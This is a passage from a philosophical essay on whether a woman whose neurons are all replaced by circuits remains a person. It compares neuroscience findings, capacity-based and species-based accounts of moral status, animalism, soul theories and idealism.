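Surveys of whole brain regions also suggest that humans share most of their cell types with other primates. *Identification of visual cortex cell types and species differences* found a human counterpart for every main subclass of cell in part of the macaque's visual cortex. In 2026, *A Community Standard Multispecies Cell Atlas of the Basal Ganglia* compared the basal ganglia, deep brain structures involved in movement and habit, in humans, macaques, marmosets and mice. All four species had the same major classes of neuron, though some groups were larger and more specialised in primates. These surveys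 could have missed a rare cell type, but they give little reason to expect that one separates humans from apes.

### An unusual signal in human dendrites

Human neurons might also behave differently from other animals' neurons of the same types. One possible example is the calcium pulses that Albert Gidon and colleagues reported in human neurons in 2020, which would let a single dendrite respond to either of two inputs but not to both together.

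The researchers recorded the pulses in slices of cortex that surgeons had removed from people with epilepsy. Epilepsy might have caused the pulses, but *Active Dendrites and Local Field Potentials* notes that they also appeared in tissue from patients with tumours. The evidence that a branch can use the pulses to respond to one input but not two is less direct, because it comes from a computer model of the neuron.

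*Biophysical and computational insights from modeling human cortical pyramidal neurons* reports that the corresponding neurons in rats lack this pulse. Human dendrites also tend to be longer. *Enhanced information processing in the human neocortex* reports that the dendrites of one kind of neuron have an average total length of 11.6 millimetres in humans and 5.5 in rodents. But human neurons vary so much that one standard deviation below their average is only 6.1 millimetres. A comparison with rodents also can't show whether chimpanzee neurons have the same pulses and equally long dendrites.

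Even if no other animal had the pulse, it would not be unique to humans in the strong sense. *Single organic electrochemical neuron capable of anticoincidence detection* describes an artificial neuron that does the same thing. One component, which acts as the dendrite, responds most strongly to a moderate input, and another produces a spike when that response is high enough. The device spikes when either of two inputs arrives alone, but not when both arrive together. Few people, if any, would think this ability brings the device closer to being a person.

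### Human neurons in a dish and in a rat

Scientists can grow brain organoids, clumps of neural tissue a few millimetres across, from human stem cells. If human neural tissue were enough to make a person, many laboratories would already contain persons. *Human-specific morphoregulatory signatures in basal radial glia characterise neocortex evolution* compares organoids from humans, chimpanzees and gorillas. These organoids contain stem cells and neurons comparable to those in a human fetal brain. *Brain organoids and genome editing* describes an experiment in which replacing the human gene *NOVA1* with the Neanderthal and Denisovan variant slowed the organoids' development and gave them a more complex surface.

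A human brain organoid has human cells with human genes, and researchers slice it up and throw it away without anyone accusing them of killing a person. Some ethicists worry that a larger, more developed organoid might one day feel pain, but that worry applies equally to one grown from chimpanzee cells.

In 2022, Sergiu Pașca's group at Stanford University reported putting human organoids into the brains of newborn rats. The human tissue grew to fill about a third of one hemisphere, and its neurons became much larger than they do in a dish. Some of them responded when the researchers moved the rats' whiskers. The group also made human neurons sensitive to light, and trained rats to lick a spout for water when the light switched those neurons on. The human cells therefore contributed to what the animals sensed and did. But few people would say that the rats had gained a person's right not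 to be killed.

Someone who believes in a special human tissue could reasonably object that a fragment is not a brain. But then personhood requires enough of the right material, with the right structure. Even that isn't sufficient, since a whole human brain in preservative has its cells and connections largely in place and is not a person. If the brain must also be working, the explanation of personhood depends on what the brain does and no longer on its being human tissue.

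### Why a biological difference would not be enough

Suppose that biologists found a protein in the nervous system of every human, including infants with anencephaly, and in no other animal. It would be a perfect sign that a creature was human, but it would not explain why killing the creature was wrong. If a woman then turned out to lack the protein, although she thought, felt and lived much as other people do, her friends would have no reason to think she had lost any rights. The people with the older version of *TKTL1* are a real example. Before anyone tested them, geneticists could have said that all living humans shared the modern version. Discovering that these people lacked it changed what scientists believed about the gene, but gave nobody a reason to treat the carriers differently.

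The protein might matter because of its effects, perhaps by allowing humans to think about right and wrong. But on Schwitzgebel and Garza's view, only psychological and social properties bear directly on moral status, so the ability would matter rather than the protein itself. A being with the ability would have just as strong a claim to be a person if it lacked the protein, and giving a mouse the protein would not strengthen its claim unless the mouse also gained the ability. Someone who disagrees has to explain why the protein should count in itself, and they can't do that by measuring brains.

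Another difficulty is that neuron counts vary from person to person, whereas all persons have the same moral status. If cortical neurons conferred status in proportion to their number, a man with 25 billion would have a higher status than a woman with 10 billion. Setting a minimum above which everyone has equal status would avoid this, but the minimum would need its own justification. Choosing 9 billion just because gorillas fall below it would be circular, and would also exclude some of the people whose neurons researchers have counted.

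Huttner stopped the marmoset experiment before birth because he was concerned about how the gene might affect the animals' brain function, not about the mere presence of human DNA in a monkey. If a marmoset with *ARHGAP11B* grew up with an ordinary marmoset's mind, it is hard to see why anyone would owe it more than they owe other marmosets. If it grew up able to understand that it was in a laboratory, and to want to leave, its keepers would owe it more, and they would owe the same to a marmoset that had developed those abilities without the gene.

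## Do people have their status through what they can do or through being human?

A marmoset that could understand its captivity and want to escape would have a claim on its keepers because of what it understood and wanted. Many philosophers explain human standing in the same way. They hold capacity accounts, on which a being is a person because of what it can do or undergo. On these accounts, Henrietta is still a person after the operation because she can do whatever she could do before it, but the standing of newborn babies is hard to explain. Other philosophers therefore hold human-kind accounts, on which a being is a person because it belongs to the human species or has a human nature, even if it can do very little. If they are right, Henrietta's standing may depend on whether someone with circuits in place of a brain is still human.

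### What a person can do

John Locke defined a person as a thinking being that can consider itself as the same thing at different times. This definition was part of a theory of responsibility, in which someone who can recognise a past theft as her own can fairly be held responsible for it. Immanuel Kant emphasised the ability to set goals by reasoning about what is worth doing. A horse wants oats, but its rider can give up riding to train as a nurse because she has decided nursing matters more. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Kant thought this ability, autonomy, gives all rational beings their dignity, and that others may treat beings without it as a mere means. He objected to cruelty to animals because it might make people cruel to one another.

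Harry Frankfurt argued in 1971 that persons have second-order desires, which are desires about their own desires. In one of his examples, an addict craves a drug but wants not to act on the craving. A creature that followed its strongest urge and never cared which urge it acted on would not be a person in Frankfurt's sense, however clever it was at getting what it wanted. Frankfurt was explaining free will, so anyone who derives a right to life from second-order desires needs a further argument.

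Warren (1973), in *On the Moral and Legal Status of Abortion*, imagines an explorer who lands on an unknown planet and has to work out whether its inhabitants are people or possible food. Art and religion would be good evidence that they are people, but their absence would prove little, since there could be people who had never developed either. Warren suggests that the explorer look for five traits:

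- consciousness, and in particular the capacity to feel pain
- reasoning good enough to solve new and fairly complex problems
- activity that comes from the being's own motives and not just from its genes or outside control
- the ability to communicate about indefinitely many topics
- self-awareness and a concept of itself

A being need not have all five. Warren thinks the first two may well be enough, and that a being with none of them is certainly not a person.

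Michael Tooley argued in 1972 that a being can have a right to something only if it is able to want it. A kitten can want milk or want a pain to stop, but it could want to go on living only if it had some idea of itself as a thing that lasts. So in Tooley's view, a right to life requires awareness of oneself as a continuing subject of experiences. Peter Singer, a utilitarian, accepts a similar definition of a person. He thinks killing such a being is especially serious partly because its death would defeat its hopes and plans.

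None of these criteria mentions neurons, so under them neurons matter only as the means by which humans happen to reason, feel and plan. Henrietta can still regret her temper, resolve to control it and look forward to a holiday, so she meets most of the criteria. Whether she has Warren's first trait depends on whether the circuits preserve conscious experience. Bostrom and Yudkowsky (2011), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, point out that philosophers have paid little attention to the status of a being that could reason like a person but feel nothing, because everyone who reasons like a person has so far seemed to feel as well.

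These capacities come in degrees, just as neuron counts do. *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* notes that a theory of moral status therefore has to justify both which property matters and how much of it a being needs. The philosopher Richard Arneson imagines someone who, in a lifetime, sets only a few goals and chooses only between two or three simple alternatives. If autonomy gives people their status, it is not obvious why this person should have as much status as everyone else. John Rawls argued that some properties are all-or-nothing even though they depend on others that vary. Points inside a circle lie at different distances from its centre, for example, but they are all equally inside it. This shows how people who differ in their capacities could have equal status, but it doesn't explain why the threshold should be set at any particular level.

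### Humans who cannot do these things

A newborn baby can feel pain, but it can't weigh goals, form desires about its desires or think of itself as existing next week. By most of these criteria it is no more a person than a dog is, and Warren accepts this. In a 1982 postscript she argues that killing a newborn is not murder, although it needs a very strong justification, as killing a chimpanzee does. She adds that other people would usually be glad to adopt the baby, and that most people would rather pay for an orphanage than let it die.

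Most of these considerations are about other people. The encyclopedia objects that such reasons, however strong, are not for the infant's own sake. They also stop applying when circumstances change. Warren concludes that killing an infant is not necessarily wrong in a society so poor that caring for it would endanger others, if nobody elsewhere will take it. Many people will reject her criteria because of that conclusion. A defender can answer that this reaction shows how much people care about babies but doesn't establish whether babies are persons.

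One remedy is to count the capacity to develop reason as well as reason itself. Don Marquis argued that killing is wrong because it deprives the victim of a future like ours, which a baby normally has. Joel Feinberg objected that a potential president of the United States has no right to command the army. His comparison is not decisive, because people do treat potential as important in other ways. Schools prepare children to vote years before they can, and a child denied that preparation would have a complaint that a dog would not. But this remedy doesn't cover a human whose cognitive impairment is severe and permanent. Requiring only the ability to feel would include such a human, but it would also include dogs and most other animals.

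This objection weakens Henrietta's claim much less than it weakens the accounts. It shows at most that sophisticated capacities are not necessary for being a person. They could still be sufficient, and several philosophers the encyclopedia discusses claim only that they are sufficient. Someone who thinks babies are persons for some other reason can consistently think Henrietta is one because she reasons, cares and plans.

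### Rational nature and the genes behind it

Patrick Lee and Robert George, who work in the Catholic natural law tradition, argue that babies and Henrietta are persons for the same reason. They distinguish an ability someone can use now from the basic natural capacity underlying it. A woman who speaks Italian can't speak it under anaesthetic, and her baby won't be able to speak it for several years. They think both already have a rational nature, because each is the kind of living thing that develops towards thought and free choice unless something prevents it. In their view, an injury that stops a human from ever reasoning doesn't change what kind of thing that human is.

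The view that people have their status through being human explains equality better than the capacity accounts do. People differ in how well they reason, but nobody is more or less human in the relevant sense, so all humans have the same status from the time they begin to exist.

It is hard to say why a rational nature matters in someone who will never express it. The encyclopedia presents this as a dilemma for any account that bases moral status on membership of a rational kind. If members must at least be able to become rational, some severely impaired humans are left out. If they need not be, membership seems to consist of ancestry or genes, and it is unclear why those should give anyone a right not to be killed.

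Suppose scientists turned so many chimpanzees into "Superchimps" that most members of the species could reason as well as humans. If status came from what is normal for a species, the remaining ordinary chimpanzees would become persons without changing. Lee and George can avoid this result because they define a nature as something in each individual, not as an average. But they then have to identify something in an impaired human that is missing from an ordinary chimpanzee with greater abilities.

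Liao (2008), in *The Basis of Human Moral Status*, proposes that a being has rights if it has the genetic basis for moral agency, meaning the genes that underlie the ability to act for moral reasons. Biologists could in principle look for this basis. The genes have to be active and working together in the organism, so a sample in a test tube would not qualify. The being need not be a moral agent, have the potential to become one or belong to a species whose normal members are agents. For example, some inherited disorders cause amino acids to build up and poison a child's brain. Liao thinks such a child most likely still has the genetic basis for moral agency, because the disorder interferes with development that the other genes would have supported. The account covers nearly all humans without referring to their species.

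Grau (2010), in *Moral Status, Speciesism, and Liao's Genetic Account*, tests Liao's account with the case of Betsy, a girl whom radiation has left conscious but permanently unable to become a moral agent. Her doctors first report that the damage only interferes with how the relevant genes work. Months later they discover that they confused her results with another child's, and that Betsy is missing one of those genes. The two children think, feel and behave alike, and neither will ever be a moral agent, but only the other child meets Liao's condition. Liao's condition is meant to be sufficient but not necessary, so he could add another that covers Betsy. Grau notes, though, that a second condition broad enough to cover her might make the first redundant.

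Liao would also count an artificial device without genes if it contained something functionally similar to the genetic basis for moral agency. Dupont reports in *Scholar ponders a future when artificial intelligence will have rights* that Liao made the same point in a later talk, about a "physical code" that generates moral agency. Grau therefore imagines a lawnmower that has the right hardware and software but is so badly damaged that it will never act, think or feel. On Liao's account, it would have rights that a great ape might lack, and someone who could rescue only one of them should apparently choose the lawnmower.

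The example is silly, but it raises a serious problem. If something other than genes can do just as well, the genes seem to be valuable for what they normally produce, moral agency, and not in themselves. Liao (2012), in *The Genetic Account of Moral Status*, denies that these objections undermine his account and criticises Grau's own sympathy for favouring humans as such. But Grau's question about the genes is hard to answer, and anyone who discovered a protein in every human nervous system and proposed it as the basis of human rights would have to answer the same question.

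### Beings that could have been persons

Superman comes from another planet, but nobody thinks he matters less than a human. Shelly Kagan used this example in a lecture described in *The Moral Significance of Animal Suffering* (Practical Ethics). He concluded that most people who favour humans over animals are really favouring persons, meaning self-conscious and at least minimally rational beings, over everything else. Some humans are not persons in this sense. In *What's Wrong with Speciesism*, Kagan (2016) suggests that many of them matter more than animals with similar abilities because they could have been persons. A man whose brain was injured at birth might have become a teacher, but a dog could not have. Kagan calls such people modal persons ("modal" refers to what is possible), but he is not confident that the view can survive criticism.

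It gives the injured man a somewhat higher status than the dog, but perhaps not the full status that most people think he has. DeGrazia doubts that it gives him even this higher status. A kicker in American football who misses a field goal might have scored, but his team gets no points for that possibility. In a passage that BioEdge quotes, DeGrazia says we may reasonably regret that someone never became a person, but he finds it much less clear that this gives us a reason to rank that individual higher now. He also describes two impaired infants, only one of whom might have been a person, and doubts that this is a good reason to treat them differently.

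In *On 'Modal Personism'*, McMahan calls Kagan's arguments the best defence yet of the moral importance of belonging to the human species, but rejects them. Kagan's official definition of a possible person covers only those who have lost the potential to become persons, which excludes healthy newborns. McMahan thinks Kagan should include them, since a future that is still possible seems to matter at least as much as one that no longer is. But then some animals may qualify too. If scientists could insert a gene that slowly added tissue to a dog's brain, the dog might become a person over several years, much as a child does, and being a possible person would no longer separate humans from dogs.

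### Is it a prejudice to favour humans?

Singer defined speciesism as a bias towards the interests of one's own species and against those of others. Cushing quotes this definition alongside Bonnie Steinbock's reply that fur and feathers aren't why we treat animals differently, and that animals differ from humans in ways that could be morally relevant. Her reply is a fair one for someone who thinks status depends on capacities, but it doesn't help someone who wants to favour a human over a dog that can do and feel as much as the human can, because the only remaining difference is species.

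Williams (2006), in *The Human Prejudice*, defends that preference without appealing to any further property. When people hear that human beings are trapped in a burning building, they mobilise whatever help they can without asking what the victims can do. Williams thinks "it's a human being" is a reason that needs no further support here. Racists, by contrast, have rarely been able to offer "he's black" as a reason on its own. Once they had to justify themselves, they invented claims about intelligence or character.

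Williams argues that humans are more important to us, just as our own capacities are. Critics suppose that anyone who favours humans must think them more important to the universe, but he replies that nothing is important to the universe, because it has no point of view. When Singer demands a reason for favouring humans, Williams asks why self-awareness and rationality should be morally relevant if being human is not. We value those capacities because our whole way of life depends on them, but the idea of a human being is also part of that way of life. Singer replies that suffering is what ultimately matters and that persons can suffer in special ways. Williams doubts that anyone could live by equal concern for all suffering. A person who felt every creature's pain as vividly as her own would find it unendurable and, he suggests, would destroy the planet if she could.

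Williams is persuasive about loyalty, but loyalty doesn't settle who is a person. A mother may save her own child before a stranger's, but she may not kill the stranger's child for its organs. Likewise, humans might be right to rescue one another first, but it would still be wrong for them to kill Superman. Loyalty also gives reasons only to those who share it. The encyclopedia observes that a Martian would have no such reason to spare a human baby, whereas a being's moral status is supposed to give every moral agent a reason not to kill it. Williams might accept this, since he thinks it is an illusion that ethics could answer to a standpoint outside human life. But then his argument explains why we favour humans without identifying anything in humans that obliges others to respect them.

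Even someone who shares his loyalty has little reason to withdraw it from Henrietta. A firefighter would try to rescue her without knowing what her brain was made of. Schwitzgebel and Garza imagine a society in which some people have artificial brains and neither they nor their friends know it. They argue that it would be a cruel mistake to lower these people's status when someone discovered the difference.

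### From the same mind to the same status

So far, Henrietta's claim to be a person has depended on choosing the right account. Bostrom and Yudkowsky propose a principle that could support her claim without that choice. It gives two beings equal moral status if they function alike, have the same experiences and differ only in what they are made of. One could argue that denying this would be like racism, because substrate, like skin colour, has no fundamental moral importance. Bostrom called the opposite attitude "carbon-chauvinism" when he gave an earlier version of the principle in *Ethical Principles in the Creation of Artificial Minds* (2001).

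Under the principle, if Henrietta's circuits do what her neurons did and her experience is the same, she has the same status as before, whether that status came from autonomy, self-awareness or the ability to suffer. The principle does not imply that a computer could be conscious or do everything that a human can.

Schwitzgebel and Garza's main argument is similarly neutral. Under their Difference Test, only a relevant difference can justify unequal consideration. They claim that some possible artificial beings don't differ from humans in any relevant respect, and conclude that those beings deserve consideration similar to ours. A follower of Kant can take the relevant respect to be rational capacities, and a utilitarian can take it to be the capacity for pleasure and pain. Because the argument compares artificial beings with ordinary adults, it doesn't require any view about babies or people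 with severe impairments.

The comparison with race is strongest against someone who thinks that protein matters in itself. Skin colour is irrelevant to status largely because it makes no difference to what anyone can think or feel, and the principle applies only where substrate makes no such difference either. The comparison is less effective against Lee and George, who already believe that a profoundly impaired child and a dog with similar abilities differ in status. For them, the same mind doesn't guarantee the same status. They could say that if replacing a brain with circuits turns a living human into something of another kind, it changes more than the substrate, so the principle doesn't apply. The main remaining dispute between them and Henrietta's friends is therefore whether the operation changes her kind.

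### Five cases

The accounts are easier to compare on particular cases. Suppose that Henrietta's circuits have preserved her experience, and that engineers then use raw materials to build an exact physical copy of her as she was when she left the hospital, with a living body and a brain made of circuits. The other cases are a healthy newborn, an adult chimpanzee and a human who will never be conscious, such as an infant born with anencephaly. Some verdicts apply an account to a case its author did not discuss.

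| Is it a person? | Warren's traits | Lee and George's rational nature | Liao's basis for moral agency | Kagan's persons and possible persons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Henrietta after the operation | Yes | Yes, if she is still the same human organism | Probably, since circuits could supply the basis | Yes |
| The copy built from scratch | Yes | Only if it has a rational nature of its own | Probably, for the same reason | Yes |
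| A newborn | No, but killing it needs a very strong justification | Yes | Yes | Not yet, though its potential may raise its status |
| An adult chimpanzee | Not clearly, but very like a person | No | Not on this basis | Only if it is self-conscious and minimally rational |
| A human who will never be conscious | No | Yes, while it is a living human organism | Usually, unless the relevant genes are missing | No, but it may rank above an animal with similar abilities |

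The accounts disagree most about humans who will never be conscious. Bostrom and Yudkowsky hold that a child with anencephaly differs in status from other children because it has no mind. Kagan thinks such a child's interests should count for more than an animal's because the child could have been a person. But DeGrazia thinks Kagan is too quick to assume that a being without feelings has any interests to count.

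None of the accounts excludes Henrietta or the copy just for lacking neurons. Lee and George hesitate over whether each is an organism with the right nature. Their account is the only one in the table that firmly includes both the newborn and the human who will never be conscious, and firmly excludes the chimpanzee. But non-humans could also have a rational nature. If there are Martians who develop towards thought and free choice as human children do, the reasoning that protects a human baby would also protect a Martian baby.

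Williams's view doesn't fit in the table, because loyalty to humans gives us reasons but doesn't give them a status. He would rescue the newborn and probably Henrietta, but he would have to decide whether the copy was one of us.

### Does her past make a difference?

Henrietta and her copy are physically identical and, by assumption, have the same thoughts and feelings. A critic could still say that only Henrietta is a person. Perhaps someone needs a living human brain to become a person but can keep that status while surgeons gradually replace its neurons, just as a citizen by birth can keep her citizenship after moving abroad.

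This is a clever response to the replacement case because it accepts that Henrietta remains a person and still gives neural material a role in making her one. It would limit what the operation shows to people who once had ordinary brains. The encyclopedia mentions a related idea, that people who have permanently lost their sophisticated capacities keep full moral status because they used to have them, but says it is unclear how to defend it.

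A person's history affects some of her rights. Henrietta owns her house, whereas the copy only seems to remember buying it. Her husband made his promises to her, not to the copy. But these are claims on particular people or to particular things. The right not to be killed holds against everyone, including strangers who know nothing about her past.

Bostrom and Yudkowsky's second principle is that two beings have the same moral status if they have the same functionality and experience and differ only in how they came into existence. People already accept this about children born through in vitro fertilisation, and even opponents of human cloning generally agree that a cloned baby would have the same status as any other. Origins can affect status only indirectly, as when something that happens before birth prevents a brain from forming and so leaves the being without a mind.

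Warren reaches a similar conclusion by imagining that aliens capture the explorer and plan to break his body into cells, then turn each cell into a grown man with his knowledge and skills. She thinks it would be permissible for him to escape, even if the aliens needed to hold him for only a day, because the men don't exist yet. But if the aliens did make them, each would be a person from the first minute.

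Schwitzgebel and Garza allow that past psychological and social properties might be relevant to moral status, so their view doesn't entirely rule out the critic's. But they reject the idea that a being's makers may destroy it because it owes them its existence. They imagine a robot with human-like thoughts and feelings that costs ten dollars a month to maintain, and an owner who would rather spend the money on a magazine. The owner is like parents who painlessly kill their nine-year-old to afford a boat, and explain that they would never have had him if they had known what he would cost.

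Suppose a nurse mixes up the charts, so that nobody, including the two patients, can tell which of them is Henrietta. Both beg not to die, and both would lose the same hopes. If the critic is right, killing one would be murder and killing the other might be no worse than breaking a machine, even though nothing about their present condition would explain the difference. More plausibly, the mix-up makes it unclear who owns the house, but both patients still have a right to live. Having once had neurons then seems to be another sign of personhood rather than part of its ground.

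### If we are animals

The critic who relies on continuity also has to show that Henrietta herself survives the operation. Hermida's *Thought experiments, sentience, and animalism* defines animalism as the view that each of us is an animal, a biological organism, and doesn't merely have an animal's body. Some animalists claim only that, but Hermida holds the stronger view that we are essentially organisms, so none of us could exist without being one.

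The usual objection comes from imagined transplants. In a case Sydney Shoemaker described in 1963, surgeons put Brown's brain into Robinson's body. The man who wakes up gives his name as Brown, recognises Brown's wife and is shocked by his reflection. Most people think he is Brown, although he has almost none of Brown's body. If surgeons moved only the cerebrum, the upper part of the brain that supports memory and thought, they would leave a living animal behind, but the person would seem to have gone with the cerebrum.

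Animalists have answers to the whole-brain case. An organism can survive losing most of its matter, as a hugely overweight cat could survive an operation that removed three quarters of its mass, but it can't survive losing the ability to regulate its own life. In humans, the brainstem, at the base of the brain, controls breathing, heart rate and much else. Some animalists therefore think that Brown shrinks to a brain during the operation and then acquires a new body.

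That answer makes Henrietta's case harder, because her surgeons replace the organ that regulates her body. While they work only on the cerebrum, an animalist can say that she survives, as she would with an artificial hip. When they reach the brainstem, the answer depends on whether the circuits become part of her. If they do, the organism still regulates itself. If they are more like a ventilator inside her skull, they may be sustaining a body after the organism has died. Eric Olson, a leading animalist, thinks that a severed head on life support could still be an organism but that the headless remains, on the same support, could not. By that standard, Henrietta might be dead while her body walks and talks. If the surgeons later replaced her body too, no organism would be left, and on Hermida's view Henrietta would certainly be gone.

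Hermida argues that a human animal must also be at least minimally sentient to continue existing, because the brainstem regulates the body partly through simple feelings about its internal state. On this view, circuits that kept Henrietta breathing without producing any feeling would not keep her in existence.

McMahan rejects animalism, partly because he thinks conjoined twins with two heads are two people sharing one organism. He thinks each of us is essentially an embodied mind, something with the capacity for consciousness. His view implies that an infant with anencephaly was never one of us and, contrary to Kagan, could not have been a person. It also implies that Henrietta would cease to exist if the circuits ended her capacity for consciousness, even if her living body remained.

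Animalism affects the patient's identity more than her status. An animalist who accepts Warren's five traits can say that the operation killed Henrietta and left a new person in her bed, whom nobody may kill. Lee and George also think that we are organisms, but they hold that Henrietta's status came from her human nature, which would have been lost when she died. To have that status, the patient now in the bed would need a rational nature of its own, and Lee and George would have to explain why something that reasons, makes choices and pleads for its life does not have one.

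## Could a soul, or recognition by others, make humans persons?

Some people would say that Henrietta had a soul, and that it left her during the operation even though the patient in her bed still talks and pleads. Others would ask how her family and neighbours treat the patient, because they think people become persons through one another. Both views ground personhood in something outside the brain, so replacing every neuron would not settle whether she is a person.

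### A soul that could leave the body

In his *Meditations* (1641), René Descartes argued that a human being consists of a body, which takes up space and cannot think, and a soul, which thinks and takes up no space. He could doubt that he had a body but not that he was thinking, and he could clearly conceive of himself as a thinking thing without a body. He believed that God could separate any two things that a person can clearly conceive of separately, so he concluded that soul and body are distinct. The theologian Antoine Arnauld objected that a student may be certain that a triangle has a right angle and still doubt Pythagoras's theorem, although every right-angled triangle must obey it. Similarly, someone who can conceive of the mind without the body may not yet understand how the two are connected.

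Richard Swinburne, a contemporary defender of the soul, argues instead from an imagined operation in which surgeons put each half of a woman's brain into a different body, and both patients wake up with her memories. She can't be both patients, because they are two people. Someone who knew every fact about both brains still wouldn't know which patient she was, if either. Swinburne concludes that there must be a further fact about where her soul went. A critic can answer that there is nothing more to know, and that the question of which patient she is has no answer in such a case.

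Neither argument shows what would happen to Henrietta. Swinburne compares the soul to a light bulb and the brain to its socket. The bulb won't shine if the socket is broken. On this view, circuits might support a soul as well as neurons do, or they might not support one at all.

A dualist who thinks the soul acts on the brain has a reason to doubt premise 1, the claim that circuits could do the work of neurons. Suppose Henrietta decides to forgive her sister, and her soul makes a few neurons fire that otherwise would not have fired. A circuit that responded only to the electrical and chemical signals reaching those neurons would not fire. As the surgeons replaced more of her brain, we would expect her to act oddly or stop carrying out her decisions. If she went on exactly as before, either her soul could act on the circuits too, or it had never visibly affected her behavior.

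Descartes expected machines to fail in a similar way. *Legal Personhood for Artificial Intelligences* (Solum, 1992) quotes a passage in which he allows that a machine might cry out if touched in a certain place, but denies that any machine could reply appropriately to everything people said to it, as even the least intelligent human can. He therefore took conversation as his sign of a soul. Computers can now converse about almost anything, so a dualist must either suppose that they have souls or find a better sign.

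### How could a soul move an arm?

In 1643 Princess Elisabeth of Bohemia asked Descartes how a soul that takes up no space could push a body. He suggested that the two meet at the pineal gland, near the centre of the brain, but this doesn't explain how the soul could push the body. Solum considers this interaction problem the most prominent difficulty for dualism.

David Hume's account of causes suggests a reply. People learn what causes what by observing which events regularly follow others, and they needn't understand why one produces the other. Astronomers accepted that the sun pulls on the earth long before anyone could explain how. So even if no one can explain how a decision moves an arm, that doesn't prove a decision can't move one.

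The objection that physics leaves no role for a soul is harder to answer. Bekkers and Ciaunica (2026), who are not dualists, describe in *Position* a future neuroscience that can measure the complete state of a woman's brain as she looks at a rose. From that state and the laws of physics, the scientists predict that she will say she is experiencing the beautiful redness of red. If such predictions always succeeded, nobody would need a soul to explain what people say. Dualists can answer that laws such as the conservation of energy apply only to systems unaffected by anything outside them, and that a brain with a soul is not such a system. This answer is consistent, but it implies that neurons sometimes fire without a sufficient physical cause. Nobody has found a neuron that does this, but researchers also haven't tracked every influence on a neuron in a living person.

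The philosopher Jaegwon Kim added a puzzle about pairing. If two guns go off at once and two men fall, the paths of the bullets show which gun killed which man. Souls have no position in space, so it is unclear what could connect Henrietta's soul with her arm rather than her neighbour's. A dualist may say the connection is a basic fact, but then if engineers built an exact copy of Henrietta, nobody could find out whether the copy had a soul of its own.

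Even if souls exist, we still need to explain why having one gives a being the right not to be killed. Swinburne thinks that many animals also have souls, and that human souls differ in being able to reason and tell right from wrong. This is another capacity account, with the capacities in the soul instead of the brain. Descartes thought only humans had souls, but if a soul matters because it thinks, a being that could think without one would seem to matter as much. Solum also notes the mathematician Alan Turing's point that an omnipotent God could give a soul to a machine.

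### The soul as the form of a living body

The thirteenth-century theologian Thomas Aquinas held, like Aristotle, that the soul is the form of a living body, not a separate thing inside it. He added that the human soul can survive death, because he thought no bodily organ carries out understanding. But he considered a soul without its body incomplete, and wrote that "my soul is not I".

The Catholic Church still teaches a version of this view. According to the Vatican's *Antiqua et Nova* (2025), a note on artificial and human intelligence, spirit and matter in a human being "are not two natures united, but rather their union forms a single nature". On this view, the soul is not an immaterial part housed in the body. Free will and the intellect's power to reach beyond the material world belong to the soul, but the human spirit normally needs the body to know anything.

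Elisabeth's question is less troubling for this view, because a soul that is the form of a body needn't push the body, just as the shape of a key doesn't push the metal. But the claim that understanding is not the work of any organ brings back part of the problem, since what Henrietta understands affects what she says with her mouth.

On Aquinas's view, Henrietta keeps her soul as long as she is a living human body. An artificial hip doesn't remove the soul, and perhaps an artificial brain wouldn't either, if the rest of her went on living as a single organism. In 2000 Pope John Paul II accepted the complete and irreversible end of all brain activity as a sign of death, because it shows that the body can no longer function as a whole. Henrietta has no neurons left, yet her heart, lungs and hormones still work together and she is asking for breakfast. A Thomist (a follower of Aquinas) could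 conclude that the usual sign of death is wrong in this case. Another could reply, as some animalists would, that the circuits are merely keeping a dead woman's organs working. Both would presumably agree that her soul had gone if the surgeons replaced the rest of her body as well.

### Dignity and the image of God

The Vatican bases human dignity on the belief that God created human beings in his image. According to its note *Antiqua et Nova*, a person's worth doesn't depend on skills, achievements or success, so unborn children, unconscious people and old people who are suffering all keep their dignity. The note warns against a "functionalist" outlook, which values people for the work they can do. This differs from Chalmers's nonreductive functionalism, a theory about experience.

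The Vatican also calls artificial intelligence "a tool, not a person". Two of its reasons are that AI has no body and that human intelligence grows through illness, friendship and other experiences "in the flesh". Even if these reasons exclude a computer program, they don't exclude Henrietta, who has a body, had a childhood and has been very ill.

The Vatican's *Encyclical Letter “Magnifica Humanitas” of Pope Leo XIV* (2026) is about safeguarding the human person in the time of artificial intelligence. The pope signed it on 15 May 2026, the 135th anniversary of *Rerum Novarum*, in which Leo XIII wrote about the condition of industrial workers.

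If God made all humans, and no other animals, in his image, then every human has that status equally, including an infant with anencephaly. No feature of the brain is shared so widely and equally. However, nobody can detect this status. A believer attributes it to the infant and not to a chimpanzee because the infant is human, so someone who doesn't share the belief has no basis for the distinction except species membership. A believer might also wonder why God would withhold it from a Martian who prayed. And *Antiqua et Nova* treats intelligence as an essential aspect of how humans resemble God, which seems to exclude humans who will never think. The Vatican answers, as Lee and George do, that the capacity for understanding belongs to human nature however well or badly an individual exercises it.

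### A mind that looks like a body from outside

Bekkers and Ciaunica avoid the problem of interaction by denying that mind and matter are two kinds of thing. They are idealists, who think that experience is the basic reality and that matter is how it appears from outside. They compare the world to an ocean and each conscious subject to a whirlpool, which contains the same water as the sea around it but keeps its own shape. In their view, a body that constantly rebuilds itself is how such a subject appears to others, and brain activity is the outward appearance of experience, not its cause.

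They apply this to replacing neurons with chips. Each chip would do what a neuron did without being a living part of the whirlpool, so the patient's experience would fade while her behaviour stayed the same. They suggest that her thoughts might come to feel mechanical or foreign, as in depersonalisation, a condition in which people feel detached from themselves. Eventually only "a speaking automaton" would be left.

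This patient is much like Searle's, who knows that she is going blind but can't say so. Chalmers asked what in such a patient's brain could support her new thoughts when every part of it is doing what it did before. Bekkers and Ciaunica can reject his assumption that thoughts depend on the brain's organisation. But if brain activity is how mental life looks from the outside, it is odd that her remaining neurons would look exactly the same whether she was calm or horrified to find her thoughts foreign.

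They cite artificial limbs as evidence. Between 90 and 98 per cent of people who lose a limb vividly feel a phantom limb, sometimes for decades. One user of an artificial limb described it as "fitting a dead thing to your live body". Amputees can come to feel that a rubber hand is their own, but only after an experimenter touches it in time with touches they can feel. Artificial arms work better, and produce more natural brain activity, when surgeons redirect the severed nerves into other muscle and skin.

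These findings show that people don't automatically accept a replacement part as their own. They are weak evidence about Henrietta, because an artificial arm doesn't send the brain the signals a living arm does, and its users can say that it feels strange. The results with redirected nerves fit the opposite view just as well, since they suggest that a replacement feels more natural when the signals improve. Phantom limbs even suggest that someone can feel an arm without having a living one.

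Bekkers and Ciaunica say it would count against their view if surgeons replaced a patient's whole brain with silicon and she still behaved and described herself as before. But they also predict that her behaviour won't change. Describing oneself is behaviour, so their theory should lead us to expect her to say that she feels fine.

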